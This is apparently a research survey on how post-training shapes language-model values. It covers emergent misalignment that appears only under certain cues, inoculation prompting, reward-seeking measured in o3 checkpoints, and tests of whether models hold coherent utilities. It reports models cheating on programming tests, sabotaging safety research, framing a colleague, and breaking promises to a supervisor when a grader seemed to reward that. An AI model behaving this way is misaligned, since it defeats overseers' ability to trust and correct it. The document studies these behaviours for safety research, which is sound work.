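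The toy model can explain this if the cue is very conspicuous. If c is 3 instead of 1 when the cue is present, w accounts for nine-tenths of the change in the score, and the model behaves badly only 1.4% of the time elsewhere. Saxena's result doesn't show that good examples are irrelevant, because all three models had already been through ordinary post-training, which supplied many good examples without the tags. The medical data also contained 1,247 bad examples and only 423 good ones, so even a mix that used all of them would have been only a quarter good.

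Misalignment was less confined to the cue in models trained on bad financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 6–16% of the time without the cue and 21–40% with it. Saxena thinks this is because ideas such as risk and investment appear throughout general knowledge. The standard test includes a question about making money quickly, so some of the misaligned answers may just be the bad financial advice the models were trained to give.

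### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In the control where users asked for insecure code, the model was trained on the same answers but generalised from them differently. Two groups used this idea in 2025 to develop a training method called inoculation prompting. In the training examples, developers instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour. They leave that instruction out when people use the finished model.

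In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the technique on languages. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, close to the even mixture expected from log loss when there is no cue. Labelling the Spanish examples with "You always speak in Spanish" removed Spanish from the model's default behaviour, so it reliably answered in French.

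They next added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar effect in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, where misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

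Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose the instruction alone adds 7 to the toy model's score. With the instruction, the model would already behave badly 88% of the time. The gradient on b from a bad example would shrink from −0.99 to −0.12, and b would barely move before the model behaved badly 90% of the time.

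Several results support this explanation:

- An instruction that resembled a working one but did not mention flawed code failed to prevent misalignment, and so did a meaningless string of characters.
- In a separate test, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. Prompts that relied on this association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.
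- Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on behaviours such as cheating on programming tests and agreeing with mistaken users. Instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour beforehand, so they could not predict which would work.

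The failure of the meaningless string seems to conflict with Saxena's finding that a formatting instruction can confine misalignment. The results may differ because Saxena's instruction changed the answers as well as the requests, which made the cue harder to ignore. Wording also matters in ways the explanation does not predict. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

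Wichers and colleagues compare their method to one use of persona vectors, where developers add the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. The logic is similar because the added direction already accounts for the bad answers, so the weights need to change less to fit them.

A model trained with inoculation can still show the bad behaviour when given a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same format as the 90 examples. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten made the claim in at most 1% of answers. When the instruction was present, the rate was close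 to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also produced the claim at a substantial rate.

They also found a weakness in the original control. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question also mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%. Giving a good reason for the request prevented general misalignment in both models, but in GPT-4.1 the reason became a cue for misaligned answers.

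Training on a model's own answers reduces this problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when an instruction asked for them. In later tests on other subjects with the same instruction, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In another model, adding written reasoning to the training data also helped, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

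### Safety training that covers only some contexts

The most realistic example of context-dependent misalignment comes from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. The models could earn reward by cheating the tests instead of solving the problems, which is called reward hacking. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

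Dubiński and colleagues then gave the models safety training on chat-style requests. They report that this reduced misalignment to zero on tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a task. The third row of the toy table shows the same pattern, because good examples from one context lowered the general tendency but not the tendency tied to another context.

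Inoculation prompting worked better. It reduced misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. The misalignment tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they do not rule out the kind of hidden cue that Dubiński and colleagues found.

Much less misalignment remained when Dubiński and colleagues ran their own version of this experiment. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The later training removed nearly all of the damage in both contexts. The toy model would predict more remaining damage, so the helpful conversations probably also weakened some of what the model had learned about code.

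In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. Most learned to cheat reliably, but the resulting misalignment was inconsistent. Among the runs where the prompt described the possible cheats, even the four most misaligned produced misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions only 1–2% of the time. But in one of those four runs, the model framed a colleague for misconduct in 27% of trials. That figure reached 65% in another run, where documents about cheating were added before reinforcement learning. A test based only on conversation would have missed most of this behaviour.

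### Spreading good behaviour

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it might also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026). They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits.

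The new model did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour. Across all 53, it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the new model did significantly worse on three.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model for which the added 5% concerned only health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, the share of answers that avoided cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. On questions adapted from Betley and colleagues, the gain was only 3.7 points and could have been due to chance.

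A further control used the original conversations from all the fields but rewarded general helpfulness. It produced no significant improvement on any of the ten reported tests. The benefit therefore came from the behaviour that training rewarded, not from the subject matter alone.

In the mixing experiments, helpful conversations confined bad behaviour to one context, but here 95% ordinary data did not confine the good behaviour. The difference may depend on whether the rest of the data oppose the change. Helpful conversations directly contradict the idea that the assistant is malicious, so the model has to learn when to be helpful and when to be malicious. Ordinary training on mathematics or programming rarely penalises honesty or caution, so the model can become more honest everywhere without losing reward. The beneficial traits also resembled norms that OpenAI's models already partly followed,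 and newer models had been improving on them without this training.

Even so, evidence that these tests measure one underlying character is limited. Across OpenAI's recent models, the average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was only 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, but low enough that a model could easily be honest in one setting and deceptive in another.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the improved model on bad medical advice. Its health scores fell almost as much as those of a comparison model, but its general behaviour suffered much less. Its score on a misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. However, the comparison model had not been through any of this reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

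### Which values change together

Most of these studies used behaviour that nearly everyone condemns. Data from a community with unusual but respectable norms might have a different effect, but one experiment gives reason for concern. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats the unpopular answers as signs of malicious intent, perhaps because it associates odd preferences with characters unlike the normal Assistant. A minority's moral views could have similar side effects, depending on who expresses them in the pretraining data.

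In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to change such associations in advance. They first confirmed that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model became broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat on programming tests, and that inoculation prompting prevented this. They then trained a fresh copy on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find faults. This copy described cheating favourably, even when challenged.

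Yet when this model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, while the five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. Some of the misalignment was present before the model learned to cheat, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left out the test mainly responsible for that earlier misalignment. The model's statements about cheating therefore poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it.

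Jose and Stastny also used the same method to create a new association. They trained a model on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical positions, and the model adopted those positions after it learned to cheat. At the scale they tested, documents could add a new link between two values but could not reliably break one the model had already learned.

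## Reinforcement learning across many environments

Developers now do much of their post-training with reinforcement learning in many environments. An environment is a set of tasks and a grader that scores the model's attempts. The grader can be, for example, a program that runs submitted code or another model that rates an answer. Graders reward different things. One may check only whether code passes its tests, while another may give a lower score to a chat answer for being curt.

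Varied rewards could give a model one set of habits for code and another for conversation. They could also favour a single strategy that earns reward in every environment, such as working out what the grader checks for and supplying it. Theoretical work from 2026 predicts that more varied training favours the general strategy. The evidence so far is mixed. A training run of OpenAI's o3 moved towards the general strategy, but the open model Olmo 3 did not.

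### How rewards favour shared habits

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check can take the place of a reward model. Otherwise it works much like training on human feedback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A common version has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward.
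3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result, usually rescaled, is the answer's advantage.
4. The weights move so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has −0.25. The policy gradient update reinforces everything that made the correct answer likely, including the arithmetic, the tone and any reasoning about the grader, whether or not they helped. Over many answers, habits that don't affect reward tend to be strengthened and weakened equally often, while habits that go with high reward grow stronger.

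When many environments reward the same habit, training strengthens it fastest in the weights they all share. Suppose 50 equally common environments all reward a model for checking its work. As in the toy model of insecure code, let the log-odds of checking be b + w, where all environments share b but each has its own w. If each environment pushes b and its own w up by 0.2, averaging over the batch raises b by 0.2 and each w by only 0.004. The model therefore learns to check its work mostly as a general habit, which it would carry into a new environment.

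A habit that raises reward in only one environment, such as exploiting a bug in a particular game, gets a push of just 0.004 on b and on that environment's w. If the habit lowers reward elsewhere, training in the other 49 environments pushes b back down. Adding environments without adding computation weakens such habits further because each environment gets a smaller share of the training, whereas a habit that raises reward in every environment is still reinforced by all of it.

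Whether a model uses the same habits across environments also depends on how easily it can tell the environments apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* distinguishes three results of switching between training objectives: ecological generalists, conditional policies and strategy churn. Conditional policies resemble context-conditioned values.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

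Reward-seeking is the general strategy that most concerns safety researchers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking, which means cheating for reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that spins a boat in circles for points, which hacks the reward without any concept of a grader. A model that refrains from cheating on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

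*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of when this strategy should emerge. It sorts each attempt at a task into one of two kinds, depending on whether the model reasons about reward, and follows four quantities:

- **Propensity** is how often the model reasons about reward. Call it p.
- **The skill gap** is x − y, where x is the chance of success with such reasoning and y is the chance without it.
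- **Learnability** is how quickly each skill improves with practice.
- **Transfer** is how much training in one environment changes the propensity and skills in another.

In a single environment, the average reward is p·x + (1 − p)·y, so the policy gradient changes the log-odds of p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(x − y). Reward-seeking becomes more common if it works better than the direct approach (x > y), but slowly at first, because the model rarely tries it (p is small) and mostly practices the direct approach. Both approaches can eventually reach a 100% success rate, and then neither has an advantage.

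Reward-seeking can outcompete the direct approach in two ways. It may start out so much more skilled that it becomes common before the direct approach catches up, or it may start without an advantage but improve so quickly with practice that it soon gains one.

Adding environments changes how reasoning about reward competes with the direct approach, because what the model learns in one environment can transfer to others. In a numerical example, reasoning about reward always succeeds, and the direct approach succeeds half the time at first. The model starts by reasoning about reward in 5% of attempts. Each change in this propensity carries over to every other environment at a tenth of its strength, while improvements in direct skill do not carry over. The model otherwise learns both at the same rate, and training stops when the direct approach succeeds 99% of the time.

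| Number of environments | Attempts that involve reasoning about reward at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 21 | 21% |
| 31 | 70% |
| 41 | 99.7% |

The change is abrupt because reward-seeking grows faster as it becomes more common. Reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts after 29 environments if it starts at 5%, about 175 if it starts at 1%, and about 1,790 if it starts at 0.1%. The number of environments needed is roughly inversely proportional to the starting propensity, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a nearly straight line. *Physics of RL* also found a nearly straight line, and predicts from it that enough diversity can make up for a very low starting propensity.

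The example depends heavily on the assumption that direct skills do not transfer. If they transferred as well as reward-seeking does, extra environments would speed up both equally, and reward-seeking would end at 7% however many there were. The simulations in *Physics of RL* used more varied environments, and transfer depended on how similar two environments were. Diversity favoured reward-seeking in these simulations as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than direct skills. Equal transfer may have been enough because reward-seeking could develop in the environments that suited it best and then transfer to the rest.

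One reader objected that the post's model ignores the difficulty of learning. If reward-seeking works only when the language model already has the direct skill, training could just as well improve that skill. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic transfers well, so being useful in many environments does not distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary competence. The post's argument therefore supports any general strategy, including honesty if it is rewarded in enough environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training would favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

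A model's starting propensities also matter, because training can only reinforce what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* therefore argues for influencing which motivations a model explores.

### Traits that spread along with reward

The toy model follows one trait chosen in advance. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula for how any trait changes during training. The formula is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average value from one generation to the next.

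In the version for language models, every possible answer has a trait score s, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. T is the average score over the answers the model gives. An update multiplies each answer's probability by some factor ω. The change in T is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term, selection, is the covariance between an answer's trait score and how much training boosted that answer. The second, transmission, is the average change in the answers' scores. Transmission is zero for a trait that can be judged from the text alone, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured in a model's internal activity, since training may change how the model represents them.

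For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct and agree with a hint from the user, 10% are correct but don't agree with it, 10% are wrong but agree, and 40% are wrong and don't agree. An update multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.1 and of wrong answers by 0.9. Agreement rises from 50% to 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 53%, although the grader checked only correctness. Soubki and colleagues call this effect hitchhiking.

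They tested the formula on a Qwen model with half a billion weights, which answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After training, they measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one, while those trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time were almost unaffected.

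This threshold makes sense because random guessing is also right 25% of the time. A model that struggles with arithmetic earns more reward by copying suggestions that are right half the time. Copying was therefore useful in itself, and only loosely a hitchhiker. A simulation in the same paper is a cleaner example. The simulated trait had no influence on reward, but it spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

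The formula also predicted changes in a model's internal features. Soubki and colleagues followed 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on mathematics problems. Features associated with high reward at the start generally became more active, and the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

This close agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the Price equation is true by definition and calculating ω requires the model from after the update. The experiments show that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from samples, but Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it accounts for changes rather than predicting them.

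A forecast of how common a trait will become has to start from the gradients. If a model takes one small step to raise its reward in environment j, the frequency of a trait in environment i changes by about α(t · r), where α is the step size, t is the gradient of the trait's frequency in i, and r is the gradient of the reward in j. This is the dot product that measures gradient conflict, with the trait's frequency in place of one of the losses. Suppose coding tasks push the frequency of a trait in chat by +0.3, mathematics by +0.1 and chat itself by −0.2. The net push is +0.2, so the trait becomes more common in chat even though the chat grader discourages it.

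Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) provides a more developed framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research verified it on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* made the same prediction from much simpler assumptions.

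### Following the grader in o3

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that follows its grader behave identically whenever the two agree. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of the same model different beliefs about their grader by fine-tuning them on artificial documents, much as Slocum and colleagues did to implant false facts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then behaves as its supposed grader prefers, the model is giving the grader more weight than the leadership.

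The researchers did this with checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one coding test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
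|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty had by far the larger effect, so the model's honesty depended largely on what it thought would earn reward. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. That effect should be similar for the two copies, so it does not explain the difference between them.

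A second set of tests used harmless preferences about programming style, such as whether to write a for-loop or a list comprehension (a more compact way to build a list). Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership during training, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. OpenAI describes a control in which a fictional EU regulation set the style. When neither side was the grader, o3's preferences changed comparatively little during training, so reinforcement learning had not just made it more responsive to any claims in the documents.

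The method also gave the expected result for models known to cheat. The documents moved behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and by 86 points in a version trained in reward hacking.

Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In one such case, a model sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward this, so a reward-seeker looked loyal to users.

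They also describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. A model might follow rules about satisfying users in ordinary conversation, yet reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. Reward-seeking can therefore depend on context, like the misalignment that appeared only in conversations resembling insecure code. The o3 experiments mostly concerned coding, so they don't show whether the model also sought reward in conversation.

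### The attempt to replicate it in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a useful comparison because its developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the contrastive method to these checkpoints and did not replicate the effect.

The two results are compatible if reward-seeking depends on the training run, as the theory implies. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

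- Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too uniform for a general strategy to win.
- Olmo may have rarely reasoned about graders to begin with. In the numerical example, a model that starts at 0.1% needs about 60 times as many environments as one that starts at 5%.
- Olmo went through fine-tuning on example answers and then preference training before RLVR, and these stages may have established other habits. The o3 run had no safety training.
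- The artificial documents may have changed Olmo's beliefs less. In that case the test could miss reward-seeking that was there.

Researchers could check the last explanation by asking each copy what its grader rewards. To test the first, they would need to train copies of one open model on different numbers of environments, using the same total computation for each. This would also be the most direct test of the prediction about diversity.

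RLVR did affect how Olmo responds to tests. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The version with more training was about twice as likely to say that it was being tested. Earlier, fine-tuning on examples had raised the rate of such statements from about 1%, and preference training had then sharply reduced it. A model can evidently become more aware of tests without basing its choices on what the grader rewards.

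Meinke, who also co-wrote the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues offer some further support for this in frontier models. They cite an early training version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its answers to suit. But the Olmo result is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking in general. The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the promise test compared only two points in that run.

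### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train on environments in stages, and an early stage can affect which goals a model learns later. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small networks that moved through mazes. Each network earned reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some networks had a single goal throughout, while others had a second stage of training with another goal, which gave 108 training histories.

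Brown and Young then placed each network in mazes with two objects, without training it further, and recorded which object it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no network had seen in training. To test whether each network's choices were coherent, they gave every object a score for that network and used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict choices from the scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the network's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

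Nothing in training required this consistency, because each network had only ever pursued one object at a time. A single ranking can therefore emerge from rewards that never asked for one. The rankings also followed three patterns:

- The networks still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share them.
- If both goals shared a feature, the network valued it more than if only the second goal had it.
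- The second goal's other feature then gained less value than it would have gained otherwise.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients, which simulates how a few underlying values change in response to reward. A simplified version shows why order matters. Suppose an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values, and each stage raises the goal's value to 2 by the smallest possible change. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red ring is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to ring.

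| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both goals mixed together | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first network prefers crosses to rings, and the second prefers rings to crosses, although both received the same total training. Only the mixed training treats the two goals equally. A developer who teaches a model one norm and later another may likewise end up with a model that has a coherent ranking in which the first norm still counts for more. But these networks are far simpler than language models, and they tended to value shapes over colours, so which features persist may depend heavily on the type of network.

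### A shared strategy can reward opposite norms

The maze networks' rankings depended on the order of their training, and reward-seeking can unify a model without making it rank the graders' norms. Suppose two graders score answers about whether eating meat is permissible. Grader A scores 70% of the tasks and rewards only "permitted", while Grader B scores the rest and rewards only "forbidden".

| Strategy | Average reward |
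|---|---|
| Always answer "permitted" | 70% |
| Answer "permitted" 70% of the time at random | 58% |
| Always answer "permitted on certain conditions" | 0% |
| Give whichever answer the current grader rewards | 100% |

If the model can't tell the graders apart, its best strategy is to answer "permitted" every time. Unlike log loss, this kind of reward does not favour a mixture of answers. If the model can tell the graders apart, its best strategy is to match each one, and a compromise earns no reward. A compromise would be the best strategy only if the graders gave it enough partial credit.

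A reward-seeking model, which gives whatever answer it believes its grader rewards, follows one rule in every environment, but it holds neither of its verdicts on meat independently of the grader. An ordinary model with context-conditioned values could give the same answers by learning two separate habits. But if new documents convinced both models that grader A had begun to reward "forbidden", the reward-seeker would switch its answer at once, while the other would keep saying "permitted" until further training changed its habit.

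However, a shared strategy need not make a model's values depend on its graders. If every grader penalised false statements, every environment would also reinforce honesty, and the model could learn it without thinking about graders. Højmark and colleagues point out that ordinary training cannot easily distinguish an honest model from a reward-seeker that expects graders to check for honesty, because both earn the same reward. The two would behave differently when no grader is present, since the reward-seeker would have no approval to pursue.

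## Testing whether finished models have one set of values

Researchers can test a finished model by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether one ranking explains its choices. For large models, one ranking usually does, as long as the questions keep the same form. The fit is worse when researchers make the outcomes gradually better or worse. Models also do not work harder for the outcomes they rank highly. Experiments with other personas suggest that one network can produce several different rankings.

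### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and it could answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would count as indifference.

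They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the model prefers it. Because a model sometimes changes its answer, each utility has a mean m and a standard deviation s. The predicted probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((m_x − m_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should pick x about 92% of the time.

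The formula could have fit poorly, because it has only 1,000 numbers to describe the choices between all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes. The fit improved with model size. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

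Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that the probability of a circular preference among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1%. The table shows how often circular preferences would occur under some simple kinds of disorder if a model made each of the three choices independently.

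| How the model makes each choice | Probability of a circle |
|---|---|
| By flipping a coin | 25% |
| From one ranking 70% of the time and from its reverse 30% of the time | 21% |
| Equally often from each of the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox | 33% |

The largest models therefore do not behave like a simple mixture of sources with opposed rankings. But the test offers few chances to detect such a mixture, because people mostly agree on how to rank many of the outcomes. For example, few writers would prefer a devastating asteroid impact to a pet parrot. Post-training may also create some of the consistency, since a reward model's scores always fit one ranking, even when the raters' majority preferences do not.

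Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and they offer evidence beyond the rankings. Simple classifiers could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible results. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. All three results were stronger in larger models.

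### Sensitivity to the wording of the question

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives from each country, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave the same utility.

This calculation can turn a small preference into a large ratio. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the gap in b divided by a. With a = 1, a tenfold rate requires a gap of 2.3 in utility. For a model less sensitive to the number of lives, with a = 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough.

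The exchange rates also depend on how researchers ask. In later tests, rewording the question greatly weakened GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions, and letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. A co-author of the original study has since agreed that the models do not have a single utility function.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and put the questions after long stretches of code. The utilities correlated strongly across all versions. Both findings can be true, because the correlations cover outcomes that range from trivial to catastrophic, while an exchange rate depends on small gaps between similar outcomes. Agreement across languages was also stronger than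 in most studies of moral dilemmas, perhaps because dilemmas involve options closer in value.

Forcing models to choose may create some of the order found in their preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that the choice depended on something. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A ranking fitted to forced answers would assign a definite order to many pairs that these models would otherwise decline to rank. However, a model that answers neutrally may still have a preference. Post-training often teaches models to sound neutral on contested subjects, and a model that answers "it depends" may follow a consistent rule about what it depends on.

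*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values. It tests whether the results come from the model or from the survey's design, and whether a model's agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts its agreement on others. It concludes that survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

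*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that two paraphrases may legitimately mean different things to a reader, and if they do, different answers aren't evidence of inconsistency. To avoid this problem, its test adds or removes a negation, so the researchers can specify in advance how the answer should change.

Numerical judgements allow a stricter test than choices. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that a $10 payment would make the person indifferent to swapping the first for the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The judgements were about another person's preferences, so they reveal more about a model's consistency than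 about its own values.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but picks B over the improved A, its preferences are circular. A test with only the original outcomes would miss this.

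The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven statements, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. For example, a ladder could run from owning a poor generator to owning an excellent one. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the rungs were in a clear order, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

For each ladder, the models compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement as the rungs improved. A curve passed if it never fell from one rung to the next. The table shows the percentage that passed for the six models tested with reasoning both off and on.

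| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Across all 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They could evidently rank the rungs correctly, but did not always keep to that order when comparing them with something else.

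Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than both larger ones without it, and when all three used reasoning, the middle-sized model was the most consistent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But the evidence that reasoning helps comes mostly from the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning added only two to four points for Nemotron and Claude, and lowered GLM's score by nearly nine.

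The pass rate is also an imperfect measure of coherence. One small dip makes a curve fail, and most of the dips must have been small, because curves that never fall could account for about 93% of the variation on average. A flat curve passes, so a model that would rather end a famine than own any generator would pass by rejecting all seven rungs.

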